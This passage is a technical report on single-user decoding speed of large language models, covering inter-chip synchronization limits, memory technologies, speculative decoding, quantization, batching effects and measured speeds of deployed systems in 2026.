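| Llama 3 70B | 381 | 2,100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80 | 780 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 522 | 2,400 |
| Kimi K2 (a trillion parameters) | does not fit | 2,600 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3,200 | 5,000 |

The entries for Llama 405B are easy to reproduce. The model's weights take up about 402 GB at 8 bits each, and LIMINAL's baseline chip reads memory at 4 TB/s. Eight such chips read the weights in 12.6 milliseconds, which gives 80 tokens a second. With 128 chips, reading takes 0.79 milliseconds and waiting adds roughly half a millisecond.

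The trillion-parameter Kimi K2 comes out more than three times as fast as Llama 405B because it is a mixture-of-experts model. Waiting takes up more of each step in such models. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, which 128 chips can read in 0.07 milliseconds, but at 2,400 tokens a second each step takes 0.42 milliseconds.

Every speed in the 128-chip column is well above 280 tokens a second, the most GPT-5 would need to keep pace with a person on METR's software tasks.

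### The waiting-time ceiling

Llama 405B has 126 layers. At three synchronizations per layer, each token requires 378 sequential synchronizations. If each takes 1.5 microseconds, the chips wait 0.567 milliseconds per token, and even infinitely fast memory could not raise the speed above 1,760 tokens a second. At 200 nanoseconds each, the wait is 0.076 milliseconds and the limit is 13,200 tokens a second.

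The table below applies LIMINAL's equation to Llama 405B on 128 chips at four synchronization times. For 3D-stacked DRAM, it uses LIMINAL's bandwidth of 30 TB/s. For HBM4, it uses 16.4 TB/s, which is eight stacks at 2,048 GB/s each. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists that per-stack figure.

| Memory | TB/s per chip | 10 µs | 2.4 µs | 1.5 µs | 0.2 µs |
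|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3-class | 4 | 220 | 590 | 740 | 1,160 |
| HBM4 | 16.4 | 250 | 910 | 1,320 | 3,740 |
| 3D-stacked DRAM | 30 | 260 | 990 | 1,490 | 5,550 |
| Infinitely fast | – | 265 | 1,100 | 1,760 | 13,200 |

When synchronization takes 10 microseconds, better memory hardly increases speed. At 1.5 microseconds, HBM4 raises speed by nearly 80%, and moving from HBM4 to 3D-stacked DRAM adds only another 13%. At 200 nanoseconds, the two upgrades together raise speed almost fivefold. The LIMINAL paper reports the same pattern. Doubling or quadrupling HBM3's bandwidth helps a great deal, but beyond that, how much more bandwidth is worthwhile depends on the synchronization time.

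The LIMINAL study estimates that near-future designs could generate 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second for each user with contexts of 128,000 tokens. It concludes that exceeding 10,000 would require different algorithms as well as different hardware. For Llama 405B, 10,000 tokens a second would leave 0.26 microseconds for each synchronization and no time to read the weights. A model with fewer layers, or a method that gets several tokens from one pass, would relax both limits. Ma and Patterson also mention diffusion, which image generators use. A diffusion model produces its whole output at once and then refines it over several passes, so it needs more arithmetic but doesn't have to generate tokens one at a time.

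Sankaralingam's talk sets a different threshold, describing 5,000 tokens a second as easy with established technology and 50,000 and 100,000 as requiring new algorithms. The only model in the talk's table that reaches 5,000 is GPT-OSS-120B, which has about 5 billion active parameters, so the easy target applies to models that read very little data per token.

### Why Erdil's limit is so much lower

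Erdil's fuller model gave Llama 405B a top speed of 122 tokens a second on 48 H100s, less than a sixth of LIMINAL's 780. Erdil's figure is lower even though it includes speculative decoding, while LIMINAL's is based on one token per step.

Some of the gap comes from the number of chips. Forty-eight H100s need about 2.5 milliseconds to read the weights, compared with 0.79 for LIMINAL's 128 slightly faster chips. In Erdil's model, the extra hops between chips would make 128 slower than 48.

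Delays account for more of the difference between Erdil's and LIMINAL's estimates. Over 126 layers, Erdil's startup and launch delays add up to 5.4 milliseconds per token before any data has moved between chips. LIMINAL's 378 synchronizations, at 1.5 microseconds each, take about a tenth as long.

The two models give much closer results when applied to the same software. An appendix to *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026) reprints a language model's critique of LIMINAL. According to the critique, the researchers used 10 microseconds per synchronization when they checked LIMINAL against real servers, but about 1 microsecond when they projected future ones. With 10 microseconds, the equation gives Llama 405B about 220 tokens a second on 128 chips.

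Later hardware supports LIMINAL's assumption about synchronization better than Erdil's. Shen and colleagues timed small all-reduces on 64 GB200 chips at 2.4 microseconds or less. Each chip reads about 8 TB/s, so the 64 have the same combined bandwidth as LIMINAL's 128. The 2.4-microsecond column therefore describes a system close to existing hardware, and its 590 tokens a second is almost five times Erdil's maximum. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 SRAM chips whose compiler schedules all their traffic in advance, also supports LIMINAL's assumption. It generates more than 3,400 tokens a second on a 31-billion-parameter model, according to Peddie in *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference*.

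Erdil was closer to the truth about the other delays, at least on ordinary GPUs. In the test by Taneja and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B took 1.43 milliseconds per token on eight H200s. LIMINAL's equation gives 0.56 milliseconds, assuming 4.8 TB/s per chip and 1.5 microseconds per synchronization. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* make a similar comparison for GLM-5, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, on eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. With 4-bit weights, memory bandwidth alone would allow 3,047 tokens a second for one user. Using 8-bit weights would halve that limit, but tests with them reached at most 500 tokens a second.

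### Faster and larger memory

Ma and Patterson, who work at Google DeepMind, identify memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the latency of the links between chips as bottlenecks in decoding. They leave out arithmetic because chipmakers have supplied plenty of it. Between 2012 and 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

HBM has improved quickly for memory, from 128 GB/s per stack in 2013 to 2,048 GB/s in 2026, but it is getting harder to extend. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* explains that each HBM3E stack needs more than a thousand wires to the processor, too many for an ordinary circuit board, so manufacturers mount the stacks and processor on a special connecting layer. The stacks also have to sit along the processor's edge, where only 8 to 16 fit. ServeTheHome reports that the chip company d-Matrix puts the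 practical bandwidth limit of an HBM4 package at around 20 TB/s. d-Matrix sells an alternative and has a reason to stress the problem, but Ma and Patterson's figures also point to difficulties with HBM. Its price per gigabyte rose by 35% from 2023 to 2025, while ordinary DRAM got cheaper until the shortage of 2026.

SRAM is fast enough to make reading time negligible. The SRAM chip in LIMINAL holds 512 MB and reads 117 TB/s, so it can read all of its contents in 4.4 microseconds. But holding Llama 405B would take 785 of these chips, and all of them would have to synchronize. An SRAM cell is about ten times the size of a DRAM cell, according to d-Matrix, and a few gigabytes of SRAM leak tens of watts even when idle. Ma and Patterson note that Groq and Cerebras, the two companies that relied on SRAM alone, both had to add external DRAM later. Nvidia plans to pair its Groq racks with Rubin chips,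 which have HBM4.

A wafer-scale processor shortens communication delays by keeping messages on one piece of silicon. In LIMINAL, a wafer-scale design with fast synchronization ran Llama 3 70B 1.6 times as fast for each user at short contexts, with at least ten times as many tokens per watt at that speed. At slower output speeds, the SRAM and wafer-scale designs were nearly ten times less efficient than the others. Both also lacked the memory capacity for 128,000 tokens of context, although the study's summary includes them in its range of 1,500 to 2,800 tokens a second. That range is better supported for 3D-stacked DRAM, which combines high bandwidth with enough capacity.

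Ma and Patterson favour 3D stacking too. Connections can cover the whole face of a die instead of its edge, so there can be more of them, and data travels a shorter distance. Even without extra bandwidth, moving the arithmetic into the bottom die of an HBM stack cuts power by a factor of two to three. The main difficulty is heat, since a stack has less surface to cool. They propose running the logic slowly, which is workable for decoding because it needs little arithmetic.

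Processing-near-memory keeps logic and memory on separate dies. Processing-in-memory, an older idea, puts small processors inside the memory die. This gives even more bandwidth per watt, but programmers must cut a model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB, about a thousandth of the size that processing-near-memory allows.

At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, d-Matrix presented Raptor, a 3D-stacked chip that may arrive soon. HotHardware reports that the company's slide lists 785 tokens a second for each of 32 users of Kimi K3, and presumes that this takes a full rack. HBM itself could also improve. *RPU* (2026) proposes a processor built from small dies with a version of HBM that trades capacity for lower energy use and cost. In simulation, the processor ran Llama 405B with up to 45 times lower latency than H100s drawing the same power.

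To increase memory capacity, Ma and Patterson propose high-bandwidth flash, which stacks the kind of memory used in solid-state drives. One stack would hold 512 GB, about ten times as much as an HBM4 stack, and read just as fast at up to twice the power. Flash wears out when rewritten, so it suits weights, which stay fixed during inference, but not the KV cache. Dense models would still be slow. A single flash stack could hold all of Llama 405B but would need a quarter of a second to read it once. The benefit is greatest for huge mixture-of-experts models, which store far more weights than they read for each token. Fitting such a model on fewer chips also reduces the hops between chips.

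### Shorter waits, distance and power

Chipmakers designed the links between AI chips mainly for training, which sends large messages. In *Where tensor-parallel inference hits the NVLink wall*, 邱 (2026) measured all-reduces at 366 GB/s for large messages on H100s but warns against using that figure for decoding. For one user of Llama 405B, the message is a list of 16,384 numbers, or about 33 KB at 16 bits each. Sending it at 366 GB/s would take 0.09 microseconds, so nearly all of a 2.4-microsecond all-reduce is delay.

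Ma and Patterson suggest several ways to cut that delay. Networks with more connections per chip need fewer hops. Switches can add up partial results as they pass through, as some Nvidia switches already do. A chip can put small arriving messages straight into SRAM, close to the arithmetic units, instead of sending them to main memory. Their most radical proposal is to stop waiting for late messages and substitute an earlier result or made-up data, provided the output stays good enough.

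The speed of light limits generation speed under any network design. Signals travel about 20 centimetres per nanosecond in cable or fibre, and chips that share a layer have to exchange at least one message in each synchronization. Crossing a two-metre rack takes 10 nanoseconds. Even with 378 synchronizations per token, that delay would allow more than 260,000 tokens a second. Optical links could spread a system over a much larger area. Madhavan (2026), in *Scaling Inference Prefill with High Radix Photonic Interconnects*, a presentation for the optical-link company Lightmatter, gives them a reach of 1 kilometre, compared with 1 metre for copper. But a signal takes 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre, and if every synchronization covered that distance, Llama 405B could not exceed about 530 tokens a second. Long links are useful for serving more users or processing long prompts, but the chips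 generating a single fast stream have to be close together.

Power becomes a problem sooner than distance. By Ma and Patterson's rough figures, an HBM4 stack delivers 41 GB/s per watt, so reading Llama 405B's weights once takes about 10 joules. At 740 tokens a second, the memory alone would draw 7 kilowatts for one stream. At 10,000 tokens a second, it would draw 98 kilowatts, about as much as 80 American homes. DeepSeek-V3's memory would draw 9 kilowatts at that speed.

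### What the projections leave out

The evidence for LIMINAL's equation comes from small systems. LIMINAL reports an average error of 7.6% on existing hardware. The machine-written critique cites 14.3%, for five models on a server with eight H100s and contexts of up to 8,000 tokens. The projections extend to 16 times as many chips and contexts 16 times as long, and have no error bars. According to the critique, LIMINAL's 4 TB/s baseline is also half of what a B200 delivers. This low baseline exaggerates how much future memory would improve on current chips, but it doesn't affect the waiting-time ceiling.

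Several simplifications make the projected speeds too high. LIMINAL assumes that tokens are spread evenly among experts, but in practice the chip holding a popular expert can delay all the others. It also assumes that every request in a batch has the same context length and that chips always run at full speed, although real chips slow down when they reach their power or temperature limit. Keeping the AI model's design fixed has the opposite effect, because developers who care about speed can train models with fewer layers or smaller caches.

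LIMINAL also measures efficiency in tokens per watt but leaves out prices. At the $2 an hour that Erdil assumed for an H100, 128 chips would cost $256 an hour, or about $91 per million tokens when serving one user of Llama 405B at 780 tokens a second. Sharing the system among users is far more efficient here too. In LIMINAL's estimates for Llama 3 70B at short contexts, lowering each user's speed from 2,059 to 1,913 tokens a second gave nearly 30 times as many tokens per watt.

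## Measurements on real chips and methods for faster decoding

LIMINAL's equation assumes that a chip reads memory at its full rated speed. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured how close four Nvidia chips come to that speed when serving a single user. The tests covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 16-bit weights, at four context lengths from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Four of the 48 combinations ran out of memory on the L4, the smallest chip, which left 44 results, each the median time of 30 decoding steps.

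### One request on four chips

Chen compared each measured step with the shortest one the chip's rated bandwidth allows for reading the weights and KV cache. The ratio shows how much of the bandwidth the chip actually used. These are the results for Qwen-2.5-7B at the shortest context:

| Chip | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Shortest possible step (ms) | Measured step (ms) | Bandwidth used | Tokens per second |
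|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 | 51.2 | 63.2 | 81% | 16 |
| L40S | 864 | 17.8 | 24.6 | 72% | 41 |
| A100 | 2,039 | 7.5 | 24.2 | 31% | 41 |
| H100 | 3,350 | 4.6 | 17.0 | 27% | 59 |

The H100 has 11 times the memory bandwidth of the L4 but was only 3.7 times as fast. The A100 was no faster than the L40S, despite having more than twice the bandwidth. The other two models followed a similar pattern. In its 12 tests, the H100 never used more than 31% of its bandwidth.

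Chen attributes the gap to the time it takes to launch kernels, the small programs a GPU runs in series to execute a model. The computer's main processor has to launch each one. A layer takes about ten kernels, so Qwen-2.5-7B needs roughly 280 launches per token. On an L4, each kernel runs for so long that the launch time hardly matters. An H100 finishes each kernel much sooner and then has to wait for the next launch.

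To test this, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records the sequence of kernel launches once and replays it with a single command, without changing the kernels. Chen decided beforehand that the explanation would fail if the H100 sped up by less than a factor of about 1.15, or if the L4 sped up by more than that. Over ten sessions, the H100's average step fell from 14.83 to 11.78 milliseconds, a speedup by a factor of 1.26. The L4 sped up by only 3%.

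The result rules out memory bandwidth as the H100's only limit. Chen also argues that slow attention code is not to blame. Replacing PyTorch's default attention code with FlashAttention-2, a popular alternative, lengthened the H100's step from 17 to 24 milliseconds. In a separate test, the default code took only 1.15 milliseconds to run 32 layers of attention, so most of the step would remain even if attention took no time.

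However, launch overhead explains less of the gap than Chen's conclusion implies. The average step took 14.83 milliseconds, which was 10.25 milliseconds longer than the bandwidth limit, and CUDA Graphs removed 3.05 milliseconds of that excess. Even with graphs, the H100 used only 39% of its bandwidth.

*Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) describes some of the delays that remain after a graph reduces the overhead of launching kernels. The GPU still runs separate kernels, and at each boundary between them it loses the data it held on the chip. A kernel often has to write unfinished work to main memory for the next one to read back. The delay before memory responds to a request has also not improved, although bandwidth has grown two- to threefold with each generation.

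TileRT, an inference engine for Nvidia GPUs, avoids these boundaries by compiling the entire decoding process into one continuously running kernel, so different parts of the chip can load data, calculate and communicate at the same time. Shan and colleagues tested it with 8-bit weights on GLM-5.1, a 744-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Eight B200s produced 494 tokens a second for one user with short prompts and 340 with prompts of about 8,000 tokens. The best conventional engine with 8-bit weights reached 136 and 114, respectively.

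### The cheaper chip

Chen's results also show that serving one user costs less on the L4 than on the H100. With 4-bit weights and software written for its generation of chips, the L4 needed 17.4 milliseconds per token, compared with 11.8 for the H100 with graphs. At the cloud provider's prices of $0.30 an hour for the L4 and $3.50 for the H100, a million tokens cost $1.45 on the L4 and $11.45 on the H100, nearly eight times as much. Chen estimates the difference at about six times.

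This comparison favours the L4, because the H100 was still running 16-bit weights. With 16-bit weights on both chips, the L4 costs about $5.20 per million tokens, less than half as much as the H100, but produces only 16 tokens a second. When the H100 handled four requests at once, its step lengthened only to 14.75 milliseconds and its cost fell to about $3.60 per million tokens, below the L4's. The L4 didn't have enough memory for four requests at 16 bits. The L4 is therefore a good choice for a robot or a personal device with a single stream, but much less so for a service with enough customers to fill a batch.

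For a single stream, the measurements suggest a rough formula:

time per token = ( bytes read / bandwidth + overhead ) / tokens per pass

CUDA Graphs and TileRT reduce the overhead. Reducing the bytes requires smaller weights, and producing more tokens per pass requires a way around each token's dependence on the one before it.

### Speculative decoding

A model has to *generate* tokens in order, but it can *check* a whole row of proposed tokens in one pass, just as it reads a prompt. Checking six tokens for one user takes about as long as generating one, because the chip spends most of the step reading weights and has arithmetic to spare. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, used this to speed up a large model with the help of a small one. Each cycle has four steps:

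1. The small model drafts k tokens, one after another, and records the probability q that it gave each one.
2. The large model processes the whole draft in one pass and calculates its own probability p for each token.
3. Going from left to right, the program accepts each token with probability p/q, or with certainty if p is at least q.
4. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement at random, with probabilities proportional to p − q wherever p is larger than q. If it accepts the whole draft, it takes one extra token from the large model's distribution.

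Every cycle therefore produces between one and k + 1 tokens. In one example, a model wrote a 38-token sentence about the Japanese stock market in nine passes.

The rejection rule gives each token the same probability it would have under the large model alone. Suppose the next word can only be "cat" or "dog". The large model gives each a probability of 50%, but the small model gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 20%. The program accepts a drafted "cat" with probability 0.5/0.8, so it outputs "cat" 50% of the time. It accepts every drafted "dog", which accounts for 20% of outputs, and replaces rejected "cat" drafts with "dog", which accounts for the other 30%. In general, if the large model gives a token probability p and the small model gives it q, the program outputs that token through acceptance with probability min(p, q) and through replacement with probability max(0, p − q), which add up to p.

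The guarantee applies to the probabilities, so two runs can still produce different text. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, found that outputs sometimes differed even when the model always chose its most likely token. They attribute the differences to rounding, because a GPU may add numbers in a different order. Ordinary decoding varied in the same way when the batch size changed.

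If the program accepts each drafted token with the same probability a, a cycle produces (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a) tokens on average. It takes one pass of the large model and k passes of the small one, so

mean time per token = (1 − a) × (t_large + k × t_small) / (1 − a^(k+1))

Erdil uses the same formula with an exponent of k, which leaves out the extra token at the end of a fully accepted draft.

At 80% acceptance with five drafted tokens, a cycle produces (1 − 0.8^6) / 0.2 = 3.69 tokens. If drafting took no time, the speedup would be 3.69, and no draft length could raise it above 5. The large model processes six positions to get 3.69 tokens, which is 1.63 times the usual arithmetic.

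Drafting adds time to each cycle. On two H100s, reading the weights of Llama 3 70B takes 20.9 milliseconds, and reading those of Llama 3 8B takes 2.4. A cycle with five drafted tokens therefore lasts 20.9 + 5 × 2.4 = 32.8 milliseconds, or 8.9 per token generated. This raises the speed from 48 to 112 tokens a second, a factor of 2.35. Drafting three tokens would give 9.5 milliseconds per token and drafting ten would give 9.8, so five is close to ideal. At 60% acceptance, drafting five would give 13.8 milliseconds per token, a speedup of 1.5 times.

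Erdil estimated acceptance rates of 70 to 90% for pairs of Llama models.

### Measured gains

Leviathan and colleagues measured speedups of 2 to 3 times on an 11-billion-parameter model. Later research often reported similar or larger gains, but usually from prototypes serving one request at a time. Liu and colleagues repeated the tests on H100s with vLLM, a widely used inference engine. One method they tested, EAGLE, replaces the small model with a single extra layer that uses the large model's internal results. EAGLE gave a speedup of 1.73 times for Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems with one request, and 1.96 times for Llama 3 70B in ordinary conversation.

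A separate draft model worked best for the 70-billion-parameter model but poorly for Qwen3-8B, even though the program accepted more of the drafts for Qwen3-8B (81% compared with 75%). Qwen3-8B's drafter has 0.6 billion parameters and took 37.5% as long per pass as Qwen3-8B itself. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figure was only 12.5%. With three drafted tokens, the formula gives speedups of 1.4 for Qwen3-8B and 2.0 for the 70-billion-parameter model. A drafter with a thirteenth of the parameters may take more than a third of the time because overhead shrinks much less than the weights do.

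The n-gram method drafts text without a model. It looks for the last few words earlier in the text and proposes whatever followed them there. Liu and colleagues found it generally weaker than the other methods, except in code editing, where much of the output repeats the input. When the overlap was high, its speedup was up to twice that of EAGLE.

Developers can also train a model from the start to predict several tokens ahead, which is called multi-token prediction. This usually works as a built-in drafter whose guesses the main model still checks. It made the 106-billion-parameter GLM-4.5-Air 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast on difficult science questions. The main model accepted 92% of the guesses in the first position, 68% in the second and 38% in the third. Liu and colleagues suspect that acceptance falls so steeply because the public version of the model includes only the predictor for the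 first position, which must also produce the later guesses.

### Text diffusion

All of these drafters except the n-gram method still write one token at a time. Text diffusion models refine a block of tokens together, so their speedup depends on how many passes each block needs. A model that fills 32 positions in four passes averages eight tokens per pass, while one that needs 32 passes averages one, no better than writing one token at a time.

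*DFlash* (Chen, Liang and Liu, 2026) reports that open diffusion models generally produce worse text than ordinary language models and often need many passes to reach acceptable quality, which takes away much of their speed. LLaDA, an early diffusion model, performed about as well as Llama 3.1 8B. But fully parallel models like LLaDA can only generate text of a fixed length and can't use a KV cache efficiently. Newer models generate text block by block to avoid both problems.

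*DFlash* uses diffusion only for the draft, where mistakes slow decoding but don't affect the output. Its small diffusion model fills a block of 16 positions in one pass, guided by the large model's internal results, which contain information about upcoming words. The draft takes one pass whatever its length, so the drafter can have five layers and still finish sooner than a one-layer drafter that writes eight tokens in sequence.

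On Qwen3-8B, this gave speedups of 4.7 to 6.1 times on maths and coding tests, compared with about 2 times for EAGLE-3, the latest version of EAGLE. The highest figures come from runs in which the model always picked its most likely token. With ordinary random sampling, the speedup on competition maths fell from 5.6 to 3.6 times. The comparison also used a general research library in which ordinary decoding is slow, so a well-optimised service would probably gain less than 6.1 times.

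### Fewer bits per weight

Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so the software rounds every weight to the nearest of these and keeps a scale factor for each group of weights. The model then needs about a quarter of the memory it does at 16 bits, and decoding should be almost four times as fast on a chip limited by memory bandwidth.

Chen tried three ways of doing this on the L4, with Qwen-2.5-7B:

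| Method | Milliseconds per token | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 62.3 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit, bitsandbytes | 59.4 | 1.05 |
| 4-bit, AWQ with Marlin kernels | 45.2 | 1.38 |
| 4.25-bit, ExLlamaV2 | 17.4 | 3.59 |

The bitsandbytes software converts the weights back to 16 bits before multiplying, which uses up nearly all the time it saves on reading them. Marlin is designed for the A100's generation of chips, while ExLlamaV2 suits the L4. The tests measured only speed, so they don't show whether the three versions answer equally well.

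Quantization helps less when overhead takes up most of the step. On Chen's H100, reading the weights and cache accounts for about 4.6 of the 14.8 milliseconds. Cutting that time to a quarter would alone make decoding only 1.3 times as fast. Removing all the overhead instead would make it 3.2 times as fast, and doing both would make it about 13 times as fast.

Communication between chips has a similar effect. For Llama 3 70B on H100s, Erdil's fuller model gives 83 tokens a second with 16-bit weights, 99 with 8-bit and 122 with 4-bit. Each halving of the weights' precision thus raises speed by about 20%, close to the 26% that the cube-root rule predicts. The savings are much larger, with the number of chips falling from 13 to 7 to 4 and the cost per million tokens from $0.70 to $0.37 to $0.23. Erdil finds quantization most useful when it lets a model fit on a single chip or server that was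 previously too small.

Rounding a model's weights can make it worse, and how much worse depends on which weights are rounded. *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) is the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi's account of speeding up a trillion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Converting the entire model to 4 bits harmed its complex reasoning, logic and coding, so Xiaomi converted only the experts, which contain the vast majority of the parameters and tolerate rounding best, and kept the rest at its original precision. It also trained the model with the rounding in place so that the weights could adapt. In Xiaomi's benchmarks, the result performed about as well as the 8-bit version.

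### A trillion parameters at 1,000 tokens a second

Xiaomi used the 4-bit experts in a service that it opened for a two-week trial in June 2026. The 4-bit experts reduced the bytes to read, a version of *DFlash* increased the tokens per pass, and TileRT reduced the overhead. The service generated more than 1,000 tokens a second, with a peak of about 1,200, on a single server with eight standard GPUs of a type that Xiaomi doesn't name. It was about ten times as fast as Xiaomi's normal service and cost three times as much per token.

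Xiaomi limited the draft to blocks of 8 tokens because longer blocks take more work to check. On average, each pass yielded 6.30 tokens in coding, 5.56 in maths and 4.29 in agent tasks. At the coding rate, the trillion-parameter model needs about 160 passes a second to generate 1,000 tokens a second. That allows about 6.3 milliseconds for each cycle of drafting and checking, compared with 1 millisecond if each pass yielded one token.

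Speed therefore depends on how predictable the text is. If the model generates 1,000 tokens a second when coding, it would generate about 880 in maths and 680 in agent tasks, assuming each cycle takes the same time. Xiaomi says acceptance is still low in general conversation but gives no figure. Even 680 is more than twice the speed GPT-5 would need to keep up with a person on METR's software tasks, which is at most 280 tokens a second.

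The cost is modest for such a speed. A server that produces 1,000 tokens a second for one user produces 3.6 million an hour. If each of its eight GPUs cost $5 an hour, the tokens would cost about $11 per million, before counting prefill and idle time. In Erdil's model, running Llama 3 70B as fast as possible on H100s cost about $70 per million tokens at 189 tokens a second, although Llama has only 7% as many parameters as Xiaomi's model. Xiaomi's mixture-of-experts design accounts for part of the difference.

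PyTorch's *Up to 580tps! New Speed Record of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on GPU* (2026) describes an engine that also reached speeds like Xiaomi's on GPUs, running a 397-billion-parameter model at 580 tokens a second. Its developers merged kernels, removed unnecessary memory copies, and let the main processor prepare work while the GPU was busy.

### When many users share the chips

Speculative decoding uses computing capacity that would otherwise sit idle, and a large batch leaves little spare capacity. Checking a drafted token takes as much arithmetic as generating a token for another user. With 16 requests and 16 positions each, the large model processes 256 positions per pass, close to the H100's critical batch of 295. Beyond that point, every rejected token uses time that could have gone to another request.

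In the tests by Liu and colleagues, EAGLE's speedup for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 1.73 with one request to 1.21 with 128. Some versions of EAGLE draft a tree of alternatives instead of a single sequence. For Qwen3-8B on the maths problems, a tree of 21 tokens raised the speedup from 1.65 to 1.85 with one request, but was slower than using no drafts with 64 requests.

*AgentSpec* (2026) found a steeper decline for a coding agent using Qwen3-8B. EAGLE-3 was more than 2.5 times as fast as ordinary decoding with one request, but slower once the maximum batch size exceeded 32. The two results come from different models and tasks, so there is no single batch size at which drafting stops being worthwhile.

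Batch size depends on how many requests arrive, so operators don't set it directly. Kong (2026), in *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving*, estimates it with Little's law, which multiplies the arrival rate by the time each request spends in the system. Ten requests a second that take three seconds each make an average batch of 30. Kong splits the work of prefill, drafting and checking into a part that stays fixed and a part that grows with the load. As traffic rises, the growing part accounts for more of the total and the speedup shrinks, so a service may gain a lot from drafting at night but very little at its busiest hour.

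Choosing more carefully which positions to check can recover some of the loss. *DScale* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that with 16 simultaneous requests on an A100, checking took up 83% of *DFlash*'s GPU time. Each request had 16 positions to check but advanced by only about six tokens on average. Cutting every draft to eight positions lowered total output by 15%, because some drafts are good all the way to the end. *DScale* instead uses a tiny network to predict how much of each draft the large model will accept. It then checks half the usual number of positions in total, with more of them going to drafts with longer predicted acceptance. With 8 to 32 simultaneous requests, total output rose by 44% for Qwen3-8B and 49% for Qwen3-4B.

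Speculative decoding can still speed up generation in large batches when contexts are long, as with agents that have very long histories, because reading the KV caches then takes most of the time. Batching doesn't reduce this reading, since each user has a separate cache. But Leviathan and colleagues point out that the large model reads the cache only once per pass, however many drafted tokens it checks, so a pass that yields three tokens needs one read instead of three.

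Reducing launch overhead loses its value more quickly. With four requests on the H100, the gain from CUDA Graphs fell from 26% to 11%, and at a context of 16,384 tokens it was under 4%. Quantization remains useful in larger batches, since Erdil's savings of two thirds come from batches of about 100 requests. Quantized weights take less memory on any chip, and chips that can multiply 4-bit or 8-bit numbers directly also do the arithmetic faster. But quantizing the weights doesn't shrink the KV cache, which has to be compressed separately.

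TileRT avoids the problem of sharing because, as of August 2026, each of its decoding servers handled one request at a time. On prompts of 8,000 tokens, it processed 160 tokens a second per GPU in total and gave each user 340 tokens a second. A system of Nvidia's GB300 chips processed 240 per GPU but gave each of its 12 users 154. Shan and colleagues describe a setup where one group of GPUs reads all the prompts, then passes urgent requests to TileRT and the rest to ordinary servers with large batches. The operator can move GPUs between TileRT and the ordinary servers as demand changes, and only customers who pay for speed need a server to themselves.

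## Speeds of deployed systems in 2026

Advertised speeds depend heavily on how many customers share the hardware. One of the highest independent measurements for a sizeable model, 3,431 tokens a second, comes from a test with a single user. Artificial Analysis ran Google's dense 31-billion-parameter model Gemma 4, with 100,000 tokens of context, on Groq 3 LPX, Nvidia's rack of SRAM chips. The firm sent 50 requests one after another to a private endpoint and took the median, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026). The next-fastest service reached 870 tokens a second, but it was public and other customers were using the same machines, so the fourfold gap can't be attributed to the chips alone. Nvidia also demonstrated 10,996 tokens a second on the same model, a figure its own presenter called "self-reported".

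Large models are slower, though the gap has narrowed. In February 2026 OpenAI passed 1,000 tokens a second with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller coding model running on Cerebras processors, as Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reports. Six months later it gave a small group of companies a preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time, running on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens a second. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) puts this at up to 14 times the standard speed, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second. OpenAI has not published Sol's size, but Cerebras also announced 981 tokens a second for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6, according to AI Prompt Packs' *Cerebras Runs Trillion-Parameter AI Model 7x Faster Than GPU Clouds*. That was 6.7 times the speed of the next-fastest GPU service.

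### Crowded servers

The speed of each query falls sharply when operators run many queries at once. CoreWeave (2026), a cloud company, ran the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 for 16,384 simultaneous queries and produced a total of 441,740 tokens a second. MLCommons, the industry body behind the MLPerf benchmarks, verified the result. Each query received an average of about 27 tokens a second, and one in twenty waited more than 5.77 seconds for its first token.

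A newer MLPerf test includes two results for the same type of system, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 Rubin chips. As simultaneous requests rose from five to 1,536, each user's speed fell from 161 to 32 tokens a second, while total output rose 61-fold to 48,929 tokens a second. For nine requests in ten, the first token arrived within 0.2 seconds at the lower load and within 9.2 seconds at the higher one, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026).

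The article recommends comparing systems by goodput, the number of requests per second that meet every latency target. Suppose a service's targets are 500 milliseconds for the first token and 50 milliseconds for each later one. At the higher load, the Vera Rubin system meets the target for later tokens, at about 31 milliseconds each, but at least one request in ten misses the first-token target by more than eight seconds. Those requests count toward throughput but not goodput, so past a certain load, throughput can keep rising while goodput falls.

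The table below converts some of these speeds into multiples of human speed, assuming a reading speed of 240 words a minute (5.3 tokens a second) and Epoch AI's thinking speed of 380 words a minute (8.4 tokens a second). The DeepSeek V4 Pro results come from SemiAnalysis' InferenceX benchmark, as shown in Morph's *InferenceX, explained*.

| Model and hardware | Simultaneous requests | Who measured | Tokens per second per user | Times reading speed | Times thinking speed |
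|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, Groq 3 LPX | 1 | Artificial Analysis | 3,431 | 640 | 410 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Cerebras | Not published | OpenAI | Up to 750 | 140 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, B300 | 1 | InferenceX | 216 | 41 | 26 |
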